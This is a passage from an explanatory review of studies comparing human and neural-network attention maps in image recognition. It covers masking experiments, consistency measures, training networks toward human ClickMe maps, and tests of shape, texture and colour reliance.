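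Both model maps came from a ResNet-152, which then classified the fragments itself. In the stricter of two experiments, 24 people read a category name and judged whether the next fragment matched it. Wrong names always came from the same type of scene as the fragment, such as "windmill" before a fragment of a lighthouse image. The network chose among 365 categories, and its answer counted as correct if the right category was among its top five.

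| Source of the fragment | People, objects | Network, objects | People, landscapes | Network, landscapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze | 96.0% | 35% | 87.1% | 5% |
| Drawing | 95.8% | 80% | 89.6% | 15% |
| Grad-CAM | 85.0% | 30% | 85.0% | 15% |
| XRAI | 92.5% | 50% | 80.6% | 0% |

The percentages for people and the network can't be compared, because guessing gives people 50% and the network less than 2%, but the order of the maps can. For objects, both did better with XRAI than with Grad-CAM, which often showed the foot of a lighthouse and hid the top. For landscapes, both did better with Grad-CAM, although the network recognised just three more photographs out of 20 with it than with XRAI, and the difference for people was not significant. The network recognised none of the indoor scenes from any fragment, whereas people were right 84–94% of the time.

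With the human maps, by contrast, people did almost equally well on objects whether the masks came from gaze or drawing, while the network's accuracy was 35% with gaze masks and 80% with drawing masks. The gaze masks were often scattered blobs, and Müller and colleagues think this fragmentation interfered with the network's recognition. If so, the network's low score with gaze masks is due more to unfamiliar input than to missing evidence.

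The network also recognised objects better from people's drawings than from either of its own maps. This is another reason not to assume that a model's map shows what the model needs. The study didn't test randomly placed fragments of equal area, so it doesn't show how much any of the maps helped compared with random placement.

The network's performance got worse when the researchers gradually enlarged the XRAI fragments of objects to reveal more of the picture, as can happen with a classifier that isn't monotonic.

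The human map also depends on how it is collected. *Do humans and Convolutional Neural Networks attend to similar areas during scene classification* (Müller, Dürschmidt and colleagues, 2023) compared Grad-CAM with spontaneous gaze, deliberate gaze and manual selection. Manual selection agreed best with the network for objects, and spontaneous gaze agreed least for indoor scenes. All three had equally low agreement for landscapes.

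### Which images become hard

Accuracy on masked images is a coarse measure, because people can often recognise an object from evidence they would not normally use. *MAPS* (Muzellec, Alghetaa and colleagues, 2025) therefore also measured whether the same images remained hard after masking. If people usually recognise one photograph of a bird but often fail on another, a mask that preserves the evidence they use should preserve that difference. This measure, called consistency, is the correlation across images between accuracy on the masked and complete versions.

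Participants saw an image for 100 milliseconds and chose which of two objects it contained. When they saw the whole object without its background, they were right 93% of the time, but consistency was only 0.38. With masks from Bubbles, the method that reveals random windows, accuracy at one setting was 83% and consistency was 0.56. So a mask can make recognition easy without preserving what makes some images harder than others. Part of the difference may be a ceiling effect, since little variation is left to correlate when people recognise nearly everything.

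Muzellec and colleagues wanted to replace the Bubbles method, which had taken about 36,000 trials for 40 images, with maps from networks. They again found that the choice of mapping method matters. Across 11 networks and 12 mapping methods, maps of the same image differed more between methods than between separately trained copies of a network.

To choose a method, they tested networks on each other:

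1. Pair each network with the one whose pattern of accuracy across images is most similar.
2. Compute maps for both with the same method and measure how similar the maps are.
3. Mask the images with the first network's maps and run both networks on them.
4. Check whether methods that give more similar maps in step 2 also give more similar patterns of accuracy in step 3.

The two measures were correlated for most networks, with a correlation of 0.70 for ResNet-50. The researchers could therefore use behaviour on masked images to estimate how similar two systems' maps would be, even if one system is a person and has no gradients to compute.

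This procedure does not show that the maps are faithful. An edge detector that ignored the networks would give identical maps for both members of a pair and so score as perfectly similar. The methods also differed little. Averaged over all pairs, the accuracy patterns correlated at 0.73 for the best method (a gradient averaged over noisy copies of the image) and 0.66 for the worst (deconvolution).

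The researchers then tested 56 people on images masked with maps from ConvNeXt, the network whose pattern of accuracy was most like people's. Accuracy was significantly higher than with Bubbles across the settings. Consistency was also higher, but the evidence for this was weaker (p = 0.07).

They also ran ConvNeXt on the masked images and compared its accuracy pattern with that of people viewing complete images. The match was about as close as it was for people viewing the Bubbles images, with no significant difference (p = 0.68). That comparison covers only six mask settings, too few to show that the methods are equivalent. The paper reports that the best method matched people significantly better than the worst (t(5) = 1.888, p = 0.009), but this t value corresponds to a one-sided p of about 0.06.

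Muzellec and colleagues found a similar advantage for the best method in two macaques, both in the animals' choices and in recordings from the part of their brains that represents objects. The consistency measure is useful even if the maps are imperfect, because it separates masks that only make an object recognisable from those that preserve the pattern of human difficulty.

### Training a network towards human maps

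Researchers can train a network to bring its maps closer to people's. Linsley and colleagues did this with ClickMe maps and a ResNet-50 with built-in attention. The network's maps went from explaining 64% of the variation in human maps to explaining 89%, and its classification error fell from 53.9% to 49.3%. The network did worse when they trained it on plain boxes around the objects instead, so the details of the human maps helped.

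Fel, Felipe and colleagues (2022), in *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*, first measured how well 84 networks agreed with ClickMe maps. They correlated each network's gradient map with the human map and divided the result by 0.66, the agreement between groups of people. The best network, a DenseNet, reached 38%, which is a raw correlation of about 0.25. More accurate networks agreed less with people. ConvNeXt, for example, classified 85.8% of ImageNet photographs correctly but reached only 22%. As in the study by Das and colleagues, a map that favoured the centre of the image did well. A single average ClickMe map, used for every image, agreed with people at least as well as half of the networks did.

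They then trained four networks with an extra penalty for disagreeing with people. In simplified form:

loss = classification error + λ × sum over scales of ‖model map − human map‖

Training reduces this loss, and λ sets how much the human maps count. The comparison covers only the more important parts of each map, at several scales from fine detail to coarse layout. A vision transformer's agreement rose from 28.7% to 72.6%, and its accuracy on ImageNet rose by 4%.

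The rise in agreement was to be expected, since the training rewards it directly. But a network could learn to have a human-like gradient map without needing the marked region any more than before. In an invented example, the maps in the last two columns agree with people equally well:

| Input | Before training | After training: reliance changed | After training: only the map changed |
|---|---|---|---|
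| Complete image | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Without the region people marked | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.75 |
| Without an equal area elsewhere | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Drop specific to the marked region | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.05 |

Fel and colleagues ran a removal test, but only for sufficiency. They took 200 photographs, half of them of animals, and revealed between 1% and 100% of the parts that people had marked as important in the older game with two human players. They filled the rest with scrambled noise. The networks and 199 people decided whether each picture showed an animal, and the researchers compared how quickly accuracy rose as more became visible. The trained transformer's accuracy rose more like people's than the ordinary transformer's did, although its training did not require this.

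This is better evidence than the map overlap that the network's use of the image had changed. It suggests that the trained transformer needs to see less of the evidence people use before it can answer correctly. But the improvement could also come from greater tolerance of partly hidden images. Revealing equal areas chosen at random would have tested this. The ordinary transformer was a published model, so other differences in training may also have contributed. The test also never removed the marked parts while keeping the rest, so the trained network may still be able to answer correctly without them.

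*Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models of inferotemporal visual cortex* (2023) applied the same training to six networks to compare them with the brain, and called it a partial solution. In 2026, researchers trained classifiers to rely on either a chainsaw or the wood, then tested them more completely by masking each part in turn and using equal-area controls. Applying that test to networks trained on ClickMe maps would show whether the regions people selected had become necessary to the networks.

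### Removing a kind of information

All of these masks hide regions of the image. Hiding a dog's head removes its outline, fur and colour together, so if people and a network both fail without the head, they may still have relied on different features of it. An experimenter can test this by weakening one kind of information, such as colour, across the whole image.

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) used this approach to re-examine the claim that convolutional networks (CNNs) depend on texture. Geirhos and colleagues had popularised the claim in 2019 with images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as an aeroplane with the texture of clocks. Networks mostly classified these images by texture, and people by shape.

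Burgert and colleagues raise three objections to the design of that experiment. The texture also contained colours and pieces of outline, so a network that answered "clock" may have used the shape of a clock's parts. The texture covered the background as well as the object, which gave it more space than the shape had. People answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have encouraged them to go by shape.

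They also argue more generally that when two cues conflict, the network's answer shows which one it favours, but not how much it needs either. A network that can recognise an aeroplane by shape or by texture has to favour one when the two conflict, but might do well with either alone.

Their own experiment used 800 photographs in 16 categories. Twenty people saw each photograph for 200 milliseconds in one of five versions, and 12 networks classified the same images:

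- **Original.** The photograph is unchanged.
- **Global shape.** The image is cut into a 3-by-3 grid and the pieces shuffled.
- **Local shape.** The same, with a 6-by-6 grid.
- **Texture.** A filter smooths fine detail but keeps strong edges.
- **Colour.** The photograph is grey.

The table shows the share of original accuracy that people and some of the networks kept. CLIP is a vision transformer trained on images paired with text.

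| | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| EfficientNet | 87.0% | 24.0% | 89.2% | 98.7% |
| Vision transformer | 93.0% | 63.6% | 92.1% | 97.7% |
| CLIP | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

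The basic ResNet-50 kept almost 80% of its accuracy when much of the texture was removed, but only 28% when local shape was disrupted. Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs are not inherently biased towards texture and that older ones depend mainly on local shape. With modern training, the same architecture kept more than twice as large a share of its accuracy when local shape was disrupted, so the architecture doesn't fix this dependence. CLIP came closest to people overall.

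These results undermine the claim that CNNs rely mainly on texture, but they still support the weaker claim that CNNs rely on it more than people do. When the texture was smoothed, all 12 networks lost more accuracy than people did. The basic ResNet-50 lost 20.5%, while people lost 2.1%.

The case for local shape also has weaknesses. The researchers did not suppress the two kinds of information equally. By their own measures, shuffling a 6-by-6 grid left about 18% of the shape information, whereas a nearly identical smoothing filter left about 52% of the texture. This difference may explain part of the larger drop for shape. A stronger blur would have removed more texture but also damaged the shapes.

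Shuffling also adds hard edges between the pieces, which may be absent from a network's training images. People lost the least accuracy in all four conditions, as would be expected if unfamiliar input caused part of the networks' losses. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge this problem and note that some modern training methods use similar alterations. The improved ResNet-50 may therefore have adapted to damaged images during training, rather than become less dependent on local shape.

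The pattern also changes with the task. Burgert and colleagues trained the same ResNet-50 design on medical images and on aerial and satellite images. The medical networks generally depended more on colour, which can matter for diagnosis in skin images and stained tissue. The aerial and satellite networks depended more on texture, which distinguishes fields from housing. Relying on texture may be appropriate in one of these tasks, and only people who do the same task can provide the human standard.
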